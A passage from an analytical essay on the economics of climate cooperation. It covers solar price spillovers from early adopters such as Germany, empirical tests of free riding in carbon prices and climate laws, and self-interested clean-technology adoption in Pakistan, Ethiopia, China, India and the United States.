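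So a government that creates a market may help foreign inventors as much as its own. But the data cover only 15 countries, so the statistics could easily miss a real advantage for domestic inventors. Patents are also an imperfect guide to costs, and the data end before Chinese manufacturers took over the market.

Other studies find that research also crosses borders. *Innovation Performance and International Knowledge Spillovers* covers renewable energy in 18 rich countries between 1990 and 2006 and concludes that knowledge from abroad contributed about as much to innovation as a country's own research. It measures the whole stock of foreign knowledge, whoever paid for it, while Peters and colleagues tested the effect of government policy.

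The home market matters more for wind power. In rich countries, wind patents respond to policies both at home and abroad, but wind generation at home has about 12 times as much effect as the same amount abroad. Foreign markets can still have a larger total effect because they can be much bigger. For a country with a twentieth of the world market, the foreign market is 19 times as large as its own, which outweighs the 12-fold difference.

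*Local demand-pull policy and energy innovation* (Gao and Rai, 2019) found that in China, only local demand led to innovation in the parts of a solar project other than the panel. This may help explain why the cost of complete solar farms still differs so widely between countries.

Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimated the dollar value of the spillover in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*. They fitted learning curves to panel prices in the United States, Germany and China, allowing for changes in the price of silicon. They then imagined that each country had gradually closed itself off from 2006 (2007 for China) until, after ten years, it learned only from its own installations.

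| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel price in 2020, global market | $424 per kW | $357 per kW | $250 per kW |
| Panel price in 2020, national markets | $877 per kW | $652 per kW | $387 per kW |
| Buyers' savings, 2008–2020 | $24 billion | $7 billion | $36 billion |

These savings measure the value of a shared market, not of any one country's subsidies. Helveston and colleagues also assume that installations, and not simply time, made panels cheaper. They hold the number of installations constant, although far fewer Americans would have bought panels at twice the price. With fewer purchases, buyers would have lost less money, but the country would have had less solar power.

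### Why the early movers paid

Concern about the climate was only one of the motives. Denmark and Japan had also worried about oil imports, and Germany had also wanted jobs. Climate concern mattered even less in China at first. Local officials there were promoted partly on economic growth, so they competed to attract new industries with cheap land, tax breaks and cash.

According to IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*, the country's solar industry mainly exported its products and had local government backing until the 2009 financial crisis. European governments then cut their subsidies, and China's central government created a domestic market to save the manufacturers.

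Political scientists often reserve the word "cooperation" for governments that adjust their policies to suit one another. When each government pursues its own interests and happens to help the others, they call it "harmony". By that standard, a Chinese mayor who gives land to a solar panel factory is not cooperating with Kenya, even if Kenyans get cheaper electricity as a result.

Under Hale's looser definition, the mayor counts as cooperating because cheaper panels make it easier for others to act. A price war in which manufacturers sell panels at a loss would also count, though few people would call that climate cooperation. The buyers need not be cooperating in the stricter sense either. In *Ray of Hope?*, a VoxChina summary of their work, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues write that the world uses these panels "not out of environmental conscience" but because they are the cheapest option.

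Whether governments will do the same again depends mostly on their motive. A government that pays for the sake of the climate should welcome foreign firms copying the technology, because the copies also reduce emissions, but one that pays to build an industry may regret the copying. Peters and colleagues warn that such spillovers could discourage governments from creating markets.

### What Germany paid and what it lost

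Solar power added €6.8 billion (about $9.5 billion) to German electricity bills in 2011. That is more than the $7 billion that Helveston and colleagues estimate German buyers saved from the global market in panels over 13 years. If the extra cost had stayed at €6.8 billion a year for the full 20 years of the tariffs, it would total €136 billion. The true figure should be lower because the oldest and most generous tariffs expire first.

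The gains elsewhere could still be much larger. If Germany's early purchases made panels one cent per watt cheaper in 2025, buyers saved about $5 billion that year; if they made panels ten cents cheaper, buyers saved about $50 billion. No study measures the effect on today's price, and it should fade if Germany mainly brought forward price falls that would have come anyway. But in a market this large, getting lower prices even a few years earlier is worth a great deal.

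German manufacturers did not share in those gains for long. Q-Cells, briefly the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and the South Korean company Hanwha bought it. Bosch announced in 2013 that it was leaving the solar business. SolarWorld led the campaign for tariffs on Chinese panels in Europe and the United States, and became insolvent in 2017 while both sets of tariffs were in force.

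China's success had several causes, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed. Bassett (2026) lists low wages, large factories and fierce domestic competition, but also subsidies, intellectual property theft and forced technology transfers. The industry therefore moved to China partly through ordinary competition and partly through practices that may have broken trade rules.

Rich countries gave their own manufacturers little direct help. pv magazine's *The world's magical 21 billion investment* (2026) reports that OECD countries gave solar manufacturers $3.9 billion in subsidies over 15 years, more than half of it in the last two years. German customers paid more than twice that amount in 2011 alone to support the use of solar power, wherever the panels were made. China paid for factories to supply the German market.

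China seems to have got more back from its subsidies. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of city subsidies brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 including the value of lower carbon emissions. However, they measure most of the benefit by the extra revenue of energy manufacturers. They count wages and materials as gains because they reason that manufacturers spend most of the money within China. The real benefit is smaller if the same workers would otherwise have made something else of similar value.

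Losing the factories also harmed employment less than the insolvencies suggest. Helveston and colleagues cite an American estimate that installing solar systems provides ten times as many jobs a year as the whole manufacturing supply chain, and installation has to be done locally. But German politicians had promised an export industry, and a government considering the same kind of policy today knows that German manufacturers became insolvent.

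### Tariffs and national supply chains

The United States has taxed Chinese solar panels since 2012, and the European Union restricted them from 2013 to 2018. The effect of these measures on prices is hard to isolate. The value of Chinese solar exports fell sharply during this period, but Banares-Sanchez and colleagues point out that European governments were also cutting their subsidies and panel prices were collapsing. American installers paid about 70% more for panels than Chinese installers did in 2020, but Helveston and colleagues do not separate how much of this gap came from tariffs and how much from other causes.

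They project the effect of the three countries gradually closing their markets between 2020 and 2030. Panels in 2030 would cost about 20% more than with global supply chains if solar power kept growing at recent rates, and about 25% more if it grew fast enough to meet climate targets. These increases are much smaller than those for the earlier period because the industry is now so large that each country would start with most of the learning already done.

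Most of the burden falls on the country that closes its market. As a simple illustration, suppose the learning rate is 20% and a country has always bought a tenth of the world's panels. If it had been cut off from the start, its panels would cost about 2.1 times as much, because its suppliers would have had only a tenth of the experience. Suppliers to everyone else would have lost a tenth of the experience, so their panels would cost only about 3% more. A tariff may even make panels cheaper in other countries for a while, because manufacturers have to sell the surplus somewhere.

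Foreign tariffs, together with overcapacity and price wars at home, have also pushed Chinese companies to invest abroad, according to Rhodium Group's *US-China clean technology manufacturing*. Myllyvirta, in *China's clean energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2*, estimates that the overseas projects Chinese companies announced in 2023 and 2024 will avoid another 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year once running. Companies that build panel factories in other countries bring some of their know-how with them, so tariffs can spread manufacturing skills even as they raise prices.

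Governments have other reasons for wanting their own supply chains. Much of the world's solar-grade silicon comes from Xinjiang, where there are serious allegations of forced labour, so some of the low price may reflect abuse rather than better technology. Relying on one supplier is also a risk, though a less urgent one than with oil. If China stopped exporting panels, existing solar farms would keep producing electricity, while a country that lost its oil imports would soon run short of fuel.

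Cheap silicon panels may also have made it harder for other designs to compete. Some American companies specialise in thin-film panels, which use very little semiconductor material and might have become cheaper still with a larger market. Helveston and colleagues consider this possible but unproven, since many industries settle on one design anyway as they mature.

Protection can also fund innovation. Gerarden, Reguant and Xu (2025) argue in *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector* that the revival of industrial policy could help or hinder the growth of renewable energy. American tax credits for manufacturers could add to the world's knowledge if they develop better panels and sell them abroad. If they only make familiar panels at a higher cost behind a tariff, American buyers and taxpayers will pay more and other countries will gain almost nothing.

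## Cross-country tests of free riding

The studies of solar prices show that early buyers helped later ones, but not how much free riding had been holding governments back. If climate policy is a free-rider problem, large countries should do more than small ones, because more of the benefit of their cuts stays at home. Countries should also do less when others do more, at least if each extra cut is worth less than the last. Researchers have looked for both patterns in carbon prices, climate laws and pledges, and have mostly not found them. This weakens the simplest version of the free-rider account, but some of the tests could not have detected free riding even if it were common.

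### Country size and carbon prices

In the original ten-country example, each country gets a benefit of 1 from its own action. If three of them merged, the new country would get 3, so it would accept a price three times as high. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) make a similar prediction about carbon prices in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. Governments put these prices on each tonne of carbon dioxide through taxes or tradable permits.

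In their model, countries differ only in population. Each person gains b(A) from the world's total emissions cuts, A, and bears a cost that rises with the cuts per person in their own country. A government that cares only about its own P_i residents sets the carbon price at

τ_i = P_i b′(A)

Here b′(A) is what cutting one more tonne is worth to one person. The price is therefore proportional to population, whatever the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. A government that cared equally about everyone would multiply b′(A) by the world's population instead, so its price would not depend on the size of its own country. Allowing countries to form a coalition strengthens the prediction, because at most two join, always including the largest, and a coalition of two sets a higher price than any outsider.

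By this formula, the United States should charge 2.6 times as much as Japan and 33 times as much as Sweden. Actual prices in 2020 were in the opposite order. The average, weighted by emissions, was about $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden.

Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices in 195 countries, counting a missing price as zero. A country's price was on average 22 cents lower for each additional percentage point of the world's population living there, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). They also found no significant relationship when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or kept only the 40 countries with a carbon price. Among those 40, the relationship was still not significant after they controlled for income, emissions per person, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels, industry, air pollution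 and expected climate damage.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. The result for all 195 countries is compatible with a range from a fall of about 85 cents per percentage point to a rise of about 41 cents. If a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, the model predicts a rise of $1, which is well outside that range. If it does $40 of damage, the model predicts a rise of 40 cents, which is just inside the range.

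Sweden's carbon price is a bigger problem for the model than the missing trend. Sweden has about 0.13% of the world's population, so if a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage worldwide, a purely self-interested Swedish government would charge about 13 cents a tonne. Its actual price is around 500 times that. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, would charge about $4 by the same reasoning, but it charges less than a dollar. Free riding alone can't explain why Sweden charges so much more than its own interest requires while the United States charges less.

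But carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy. Germany's feed-in tariff cost electricity customers billions of euros a year without putting a price on carbon, and American governments have often preferred tax credits. A large country could therefore make a serious effort and still score close to zero on a measure based on carbon prices.

Pledges show the opposite pattern. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* (Chen and Zeckhauser, 2016) examined countries' pledges before the Paris conference. Larger nations pledged much more in proportion to both their national income and their past emissions, which Chen and Zeckhauser interpret as "cheap riding" by the smaller ones. The free-rider account predicts this pattern, but a government spends nothing on a pledge until it carries it out. Large emitters also face more diplomatic pressure to make impressive pledges.

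Schmidt and colleagues suggest other reasons for weak carbon prices, including fear of losing industry to foreign competitors, lobbying and a lack of public support. They cite a survey of experts from the UN climate talks and the IPCC, who rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle and ranked free riding below most of the others. If the main reason is fear of foreign competition, a carbon charge on imports may do more good than sanctions on countries that refuse to join a climate club.

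### Whether countries act when others do

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tests whether countries' efforts are strategic substitutes or complements. He uses a database of climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union adopted between 1990 and 2024, and compares the laws each country passed in a given year with the number passed elsewhere the year before. He controls for permanent differences between countries and for a steady trend in each one.

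The relationship is clearly positive, whereas it should be negative if efforts are substitutes. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubles, a country's chance of passing at least one law the following year is 19 percentage points higher. In an average year that chance is about 34%. Melnick finds a similar pattern in two indexes of how strict climate and environmental policies are, covering 40 and 50 jurisdictions. When the average score of other jurisdictions rises by one point, a country's own score is about 0.85 points higher the next year.

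Common trends could explain much of this. The analysis of laws has 7,000 observations, but in any one year the number of laws passed elsewhere is nearly the same for every country, so the analysis effectively compares about 35 years with one another. If a climate summit or a fall in solar prices led many parliaments to pass laws over two or three years, the relationship would be positive even if no government responded to the others. Controlling for a steady trend in each country does not remove these bursts of lawmaking. In an earlier version of the paper, Melnick also reports results without those trends, and the relationship is positive either way. He describes the results as correlations and makes no causal claim.

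The database also includes laws on adapting to climate change, such as flood defences, which mainly protect the country that pays for them. Governments have no free-riding incentive to neglect these, so including them makes substitution harder to find.

Passing a law also doesn't guarantee lower emissions, because a parliament that free-rides can pass one with a distant target and no budget. Bättig and Bernauer studied data on 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

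### The American elections

Melnick's second test uses the American elections of 2016 and 2020. Donald Trump had promised to leave the Paris Agreement and Joe Biden had promised to take climate policy seriously, so each result changed what other governments could expect from one of the world's largest emitters. If countries' efforts are substitutes, other countries should have passed more laws after Trump's win, to make up for weaker American action, and fewer after Biden's.

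The method, a regression discontinuity in time, fits one line to monthly law-making before the election and another to law-making after it, then measures the gap between them on election day. After Biden's win, the logged number of laws rose by 0.067, compared with an average of 0.105 over the period. The chance that a country passed a law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.6%. After Trump's win, the estimate was −0.009, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

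The 2016 result is close to zero, but it is still useful evidence against substitution. Its margin of error excludes an increase of more than about a quarter of the average, so other countries did not pass many more laws to compensate for Trump.

The increase in 2020 is harder to credit to Biden. Legislation usually takes months or years, so a law passed in the weeks after the vote was probably well under way before it. The method also used data from more than four years on either side of the election, although it gave more weight to the months closest to the vote. During that time the pandemic disrupted parliaments, governments wrote recovery packages, and countries prepared new pledges for the Glasgow conference. Melnick reports that the result holds under further controls, which he says account for influences such as the pandemic. But the election happened on the same day for every country,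 so the test has no comparison group that was exposed to the other events of the period but not to Biden's win.

Houser, Larsen and Greenstone use another measure, the US Climate Reciprocity Ratio, which is the emissions cuts pledged by the rest of the world divided by those pledged by the United States. If the United States pledged to cut a billion tonnes and other countries pledged to cut four billion, the ratio would be 4. It would be 4 even if the other countries would have made the same pledges without the US pledge, so the ratio alone does not measure how they responded.

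Experiments can avoid this difficulty, but only when studying public opinion. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries that tested whether foreign governments' pledges increase public support for ambitious climate policy. In these experiments, only unconditional pledges increased support. Offers to act if others act did not, although they are the natural offer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This supports Hale's view that leaders should start without waiting for a deal, though a government may not follow its voters.

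### Melnick's model of learning

Melnick built a model to explain why countries' efforts might be complements. Two governments, unsure whether green policy pays, choose in turn how much effort to make. Each has private evidence about the economic return, such as its own officials' studies. The second government sees the first one's effort but not its evidence, and a large effort suggests that the evidence was encouraging.

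Each country's payoff is θg(A) − c(a), where θ is the unknown return, A is the two countries' combined effort, and c(a) is the cost of a country's own effort. Because g rises more slowly as A grows, the first country's effort makes additional effort less valuable, which tempts the second country to free-ride. But that effort also raises the second country's estimate of θ.

To compare the two effects with invented numbers, suppose g is the square root of total effort and each unit of effort costs the second country 0.5. The second country then does best by bringing total effort up to the square of its estimate of θ. Before it sees what the first country does, its prior estimate is 2 and its own evidence also points to 2. It gives equal weight to its prior, its own evidence and the first country's evidence.

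| First country's effort | What the second country learns | Its estimate of θ | Total effort it aims for | Its own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first country's evidence also points to 2 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Nothing new | 2.00 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | The first country's evidence points to 3.66 | 2.55 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

If the second country learns nothing, it cuts its effort by as much as the first country raises its own, so the climate gains nothing. If it learns from the first country's decision, it raises its own effort by half. (In the model's equilibrium, an effort of 2 would reveal the figure of 3.66 if each unit of effort cost the first country 1.33.) Melnick concludes that learning outweighs free riding when countries' optimism about the return is high relative to their aversion to a risky investment. Learning can also discourage action, because a country that does little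 suggests that green policy isn't worthwhile.

Melnick tests the model by comparing beliefs with policies. In 31 European and Latin American countries, policy was stricter when the public considered climate change a more serious problem. But people can worry about the climate and still expect green policy to be expensive, so concern is a poor measure of the belief the model describes. He also uses a survey in which about 900 climate negotiators and scientists rated countries' pledges in late 2020 and early 2021. Countries whose pledges they considered more ambitious had stricter policies over the next three years, but a rating one point higher on a five-point scale went with a policy score only about 0.02 points higher on a ten-point scale. The experts may also just have been good at recognising which governments were serious.

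His country cases are similarly ambiguous. South Korea's president Moon Jae-in campaigned in 2020 on a Green New Deal openly modelled on the European Union's, and Korean and European officials compared proposals in a joint working group. That looks like learning about policy. South Africa's president Jacob Zuma made a surprise pledge at the 2009 Copenhagen summit to cut emissions 34% below their expected level by 2020. He never explained why, and observers have suggested he was responding to pledges from China, India and Brazil. He may have been keeping up with his peers without learning anything about the economics.

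### The dispute over domestic conflict

The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; published in a journal in 2020) that the main obstacle to climate policy lies inside countries. After reviewing statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, they conclude that climate policy is mostly a fight between domestic winners and losers, such as a solar installer and the owner of a coal mine. By their account, governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and with or without a treaty to stop free riding.

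They also claim, more modestly, that free riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour. The United States' decision to stay out of the Kyoto Protocol, for example, fits both explanations. Its leaders may have wanted other countries to bear the cost, or they may have been protecting American industries.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that the standard models don't make the predictions Aklin and Mildenberger tested, which were that countries reciprocate each other's policies and that they do nothing without a treaty. In Harstad's basic model, for example, free riding is severe, yet each country makes some effort without a treaty, and makes the same effort however much the others do. A researcher looking for either pattern would therefore not detect the free riding.

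Kennard and Schnakenberg are right on this point, and their objection also applies to Melnick's tests. In Harstad's model, different countries' efforts are neither substitutes nor complements. They would become substitutes only if extra cuts became less valuable as other countries did more. Melnick acknowledges that substitution is different from doing too little. His results are evidence against models that assume substitution, but governments could do more when others do more and still ignore most of the harm their emissions cause abroad.

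Aklin and Mildenberger replied to the comment in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), maintaining that there is still no evidence for the free-rider account. Their complaint about the burden of proof is fair, because a theory gains no support from surviving a bad test. Schmidt and colleagues' test is more useful because their prediction about country size follows directly from the assumption that governments ignore foreign damage, whether or not countries respond to one another. The failure to find the predicted pattern in carbon prices is therefore better evidence against the simple free-rider model than anything in the exchange, although the pledges that Chen and Zeckhauser studied support the model.

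Both explanations can be true. A government has to overcome opposition from coal owners to cut emissions, and it has less reason to do so if most of the benefit goes to foreigners. Zhang (2023), in *Collective Action and Distributive Conflict*, examines both explanations without giving either priority.

### Separating falling costs from imitation

None of these studies isolates the effect of falling technology costs. In Melnick's model, the cost of effort never changes, and the first country only reveals an existing return. In Hale's account, early action makes later action cheaper. Both mechanisms lead later countries to do more, but so would imitation or diplomatic pressure, and researchers can't tell these explanations apart by counting laws.

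The one-year gap in Melnick's analysis of laws is also too short for a learning curve to lower prices much. Prices respond only after a law has created demand and manufacturers have built factories. Over a year, falling costs could even make efforts look like substitutes, as with the two governments that each wait for the other to buy the first wind farm. Hale's theory is therefore compatible with a negative relationship from one year to the next and a positive one over a decade.

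Researchers could learn more by comparing technologies. If falling costs are the main cause, policies supporting solar power should spread after panel prices drop, while rules for cement works, where carbon capture remains expensive, should spread much less. If governments are mainly copying each other, both kinds of policy should spread. Researchers could also compare countries that tax imported panels with their neighbours, which can see the same foreign laws but pay less to follow them.

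## What later adopters did once clean technology was cheap

Individual countries are better evidence of why people buy clean technology than counts of laws and carbon prices, which show little about motives. If Hale is right, the later adopters should be places with a lot to gain privately, and they should buy without needing a promise from anyone else.

### Pakistan's unplanned solar boom

Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of solar equipment in 2024, twice as much as the year before, according to a government report described in Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026). Nobody knows exactly how much solar capacity is running, because most owners use the electricity themselves rather than selling it to the grid. Jones, Imran and colleagues (2026), in *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy*, put the total at 38 gigawatts in June 2025. Of this,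 27 gigawatts had been added in two years, equal to the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in the country. Other estimates for 2025 range from 27.5 gigawatts, based on satellite images, to 47, based on Chinese export records. The higher figure is an upper limit, since some panels were still in storage or in transit. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) was reporting 51 gigawatts. Bilal (2026), in *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW*, gives the official figure for rooftop solar in June 2026 as just under 7 gigawatts. It is probably so much lower because it covers only systems registered to sell power.

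The buyers wanted cheaper electricity and fewer blackouts. The World Resources Institute reports that electricity tariffs rose by 155% in three years as the government withdrew subsidies, while panel prices fell by nearly half. Jones and colleagues cite a cost of about 20 rupees per kilowatt-hour for a home solar system with a medium-sized battery, compared with 40 for grid electricity and about 120 for a diesel generator. Almost a fifth of households now have solar, and 73% of those are in rural areas, where the grid is least reliable or doesn't exist.

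Cheap panels alone were probably not enough. If the tariff rose 155% to reach 40 rupees, it started at about 16, which is less than electricity from a home system with a battery costs today. General inflation explains some of the rise, but Pakistan would surely have bought fewer panels if its grid electricity had stayed cheap. Higher tariffs alone probably wouldn't have been enough either, because few households could have afforded panels at 2010 prices.

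The government helped, mostly without meaning to start a boom. It exempted panels from import duties and sales tax until mid-2025, and its net-metering rules credited owners with the full retail price for each unit they exported. It has since put a 10% tax on imported panels, and in February 2026 it moved new solar users to net billing, which pays less for exports, as Pakistan Tribune's *Net Billing vs Net Metering in Pakistan* (2026) explains. In December, Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026) reported that Lahore's electricity company was switching solar users to net billing too.

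The reason is that solar owners have stopped paying for the grid. The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026) describes how the grid's fixed costs are being shared by fewer and fewer customers. If 100 equal customers share those costs and 30 of them leave, each of the other 70 pays 43% more, which gives them a stronger reason to leave. People too poor to buy panels can't leave. In *Pakistan's Solar Surge*, Bazilian puts the share of low-income households unable to take part at 38%.

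Jones and colleagues expect lower payments for exports to encourage people to buy batteries, so the lower payments may not bring customers back. Battery imports had already risen by 220% in 2025, according to ESS News' *Pakistan imports 4.6 GWh of BESS in 2025* (2026).

Pakistan fits Hale's prediction well in one respect, because millions of people there adopted clean technology without caring what other countries did. But they were households, farmers and factory owners, not the government, which signs the climate treaties and is now trying to limit its losses from the switch.

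*The solar boom outrunning the grid* (Rosenow, 2026) describes similar solar booms in Lebanon, Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Zambia and Yemen. Solar's share of Lebanon's electricity rose from under 1% in 2019 to around 30%. These are hot countries with expensive energy and fragile grids, so they had a lot to gain. This fits Hale's theory, which predicts that countries with more to gain adopt sooner. But Rosenow picked countries where solar had already taken off, and a fair test would also include hot countries with fragile grids that bought few panels.

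### Ethiopia's ban on petrol cars

Ethiopia forced the switch to electric vehicles by banning imports of petrol and diesel cars in January 2024, the first country to do so. It later extended the ban to trucks and to kits for assembling petrol and diesel cars, according to Energy Transition Africa's *Ethiopia Banned Petrol Cars but Climate Was Never the Real Story* (2026). The government charges a 15% tariff on complete electric vehicles, 5% on partly assembled ones and almost nothing on parts.

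The Star's *EV sales boom in Ethiopia* (2026) attributes the ban more to the strain on the budget than to climate ambitions. Ethiopia defaulted on its bonds in 2023, and WRI's African office reports that fuel imports cost $3.6 billion in 2024, equal to 95% of what the country earned from exporting goods. Ethiopia has to pay for that fuel in foreign currency, while 97% of its electricity comes from its own hydropower. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, a new hydropower plant on the Blue Nile, should roughly double the country's electricity output.

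The number of electric vehicles in Ethiopia is uncertain. The state electricity company counted more than 140,000 in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia's electricity provider commissions EV charging center amid state-driven push for e-mobility* (2026), out of roughly 1.2 million vehicles. But a US government agency estimated only about 30,000 in 2024, and Chinese trade data in AP's *Fuel shortages and high prices push adoption of EVs in Africa* show about 64,000 electric vehicles going to all of Africa in 2024 and 2025 combined. The Ethiopian total may include motorcycles, vehicles assembled from kits, or imports through other countries. For cars alone, Energy for Growth Hub's *New Data Puts Ethiopia Among Global EV Leaders* (2026) counts about 15,000 electric ones in 2024, nearly 5% of all cars in Ethiopia, compared with 2.7% in the United States.

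Drivers could not import petrol cars, so these figures don't show that they would have chosen electric ones over petrol. Cheap batteries lowered the cost of the policy to the government. At 2010 battery prices, the same ban would have been close to a ban on importing cars. Even now, few electric models cost less than $11,000, in a country where average income is about $1,100 a year. Nearly all the electric cars are in the capital.

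Ethiopia's ban is self-interested, just as Hale predicts, but the state is the one that benefits. The government saves foreign currency, while people who want to buy petrol cars have fewer choices. In Pakistan, by contrast, private buyers gained and the government lost revenue.

### China and India

China, now by far the largest buyer of solar panels, wanted industrial growth, less dependence on imported oil and gas, and cleaner air. Electric cars now make up about half of new car sales there, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a 4.6% fall in Chinese oil emissions this year, though high oil prices also contributed. According to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, China accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid worldwide.

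Chinese solar developers still respond strongly to state support. Projects that connected to the grid before June 2025 could get a guaranteed price, while later ones had to sell much more of their power at market prices. Developers installed about 93 gigawatts in May 2025 and about 14 in June.

India added about 38 gigawatts of solar in 2025, bringing its total to about 136. Its government wants 500 gigawatts of non-fossil capacity by 2030 and holds auctions in which developers compete to sell power at the lowest price. Winning solar bids have been around 2.5 rupees (3 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, which would be hard for a new coal plant to match. India also wants to import less fuel and build up its own panel makers. It taxes foreign panels to help those makers, which means giving up some of the savings that early movers created.

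China and India are both still building coal plants. China opened nearly 80 gigawatts in 2025, and India plans to add close to 100 by the mid-2030s. Their governments want power available on hot evenings, and the mining regions want the jobs. But a new plant doesn't have to run all the time. Lauri Myllyvirta found that coal-fired generation fell by 1.6% in China and 3% in India in 2025, the first time in half a century that it fell in both countries in the same year. Mild weather contributed to India's decline. India's total fossil emissions are on course to rise by 4.4% in 2026, faster than their average over the past decade.

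### The United States after 2025

The United States fits Hale's argument less well, because its federal government turned against clean technology after it became cheap. Donald Trump ordered the second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. In July 2025 he signed a law that ended the $7,500 tax credit for new electric cars in September. The law also ended the credits for wind and solar farms, except those that began construction by July 2026 or open by the end of 2027. Officials have also slowed or blocked permits.

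US electric car sales fell from about 438,000 in the last three months of the credit to about 234,000 in the next three, according to the research firm Cox Automotive. Some people had bought early to get the credit, so the drop is larger than the lasting effect of ending it. Even so, many Americans were clearly not ready to pay the full price.

Solar held up better. The US Energy Information Administration reported early in 2026 that developers planned to open 43 gigawatts of large solar farms that year, compared with 27 in 2025. About two-fifths of the planned capacity was in Texas, which has no state climate target but has an electricity market that lets developers build quickly. Some projects may be delayed, and the figures include a rush to qualify for the expiring credits, so clear evidence of how solar does without subsidies will come only after 2027.

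Permits may be a bigger obstacle than price, since developers can't build even cheap projects without approval. *Federal permitting red tape puts 30% of US solar pipeline at risk* (Willis, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that federal scrutiny threatened 92 gigawatts of renewable projects worth more than $121 billion.

Hale's theory predicts that other countries will carry on when an early mover drops out, as long as costs stay down. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement did not make Chinese solar panels more expensive for buyers such as farmers in Pakistan. The rest of the world did keep installing panels in 2025, and no mass departure from the agreement had followed by January 2026.

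But fear of fuel shortages may explain some of the continued demand in 2026. A war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes, and countries that import fuel would have wanted alternatives regardless of US policy. allAfrica reports that Ethiopia's transport ministry cited the oil shock as a reason to speed up the switch to electric vehicles.

American withdrawal did more damage where progress depended on American money. In March 2025 the United States left the partnerships through which rich countries had promised to help South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal. Other donors stayed, but cheaper solar panels do not replace grants to close coal plants or retrain their workers.

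### Adding clean energy and retiring fossil fuels

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement should fall by about 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Oil emissions are down 1.9%, largely because of the Iran conflict, and gas emissions are down 0.3%, but coal emissions are up 0.6%. Including deforestation and other land-use changes, total emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

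Emissions have stayed this high despite the solar boom because energy demand is growing too. Carbon Brief reports that the growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising demand would otherwise cause. If demand kept growing at the same rate, clean energy would have to grow about one and a half times as fast as it does now to cancel out the increase, and faster still to reduce fossil fuel use.

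Pakistan shows how cheap energy can create new demand as well as replace old fuel. Jones and colleagues compare the years ending in June 2023 and June 2025:

| Users | Total electricity use | Solar generation | Electricity from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Up 32% | From 7 to 23 TWh | Up 6% |
| Industry | Up 22% | From 4 to 13 TWh | Down 6% |
| Farms | Up 34% | From 3 to 11 TWh | Down 38% |
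| Shops and offices | Up 39% | From 1 to 4 TWh | Up 8% |

Small-scale solar generation grew by 36 terawatt-hours, while electricity from the grid fell by only about 3%. Families used much of the new power for fans and air conditioners. These do a lot of good in a country where temperatures can pass 45°C, but they don't reduce emissions.

The electricity figures understate how much fuel solar replaced, because a farmer who swaps a diesel pump for a solar one appears in them as a new electricity user. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of irrigation wells with diesel pumps dropped from 79% to 28%, saving about 1.9 billion litres of diesel a year. Farmers also dug more wells, and cheap pumping may exhaust the groundwater. Jones and colleagues estimate that solar had saved Pakistan more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports by February 2026. Other buyers will have bought some of that fuel at a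 slightly lower price, so global emissions probably fell by less than Pakistan's imports did.

Solar power may be cheap enough to discourage new coal plants but still too expensive to replace old ones. Suppose a new coal plant would produce electricity for $70 per megawatt-hour, including the cost of building it, while an old one can keep running for $30. A solar farm at the 2025 average of $44 is cheaper than the new plant but more expensive than the old one. For the old plant to close, solar power has to become much cheaper, or a government has to tax the plant's emissions or order it to shut down.

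Pakistan has coal and gas plants that stand idle for much of the year, but it must still pay their owners for keeping them available. Many were built with Chinese loans in dollars, and those debts remain even when the plants stop running. Solar power has reduced the fuel the plants burn but has not cancelled the payments to their owners.

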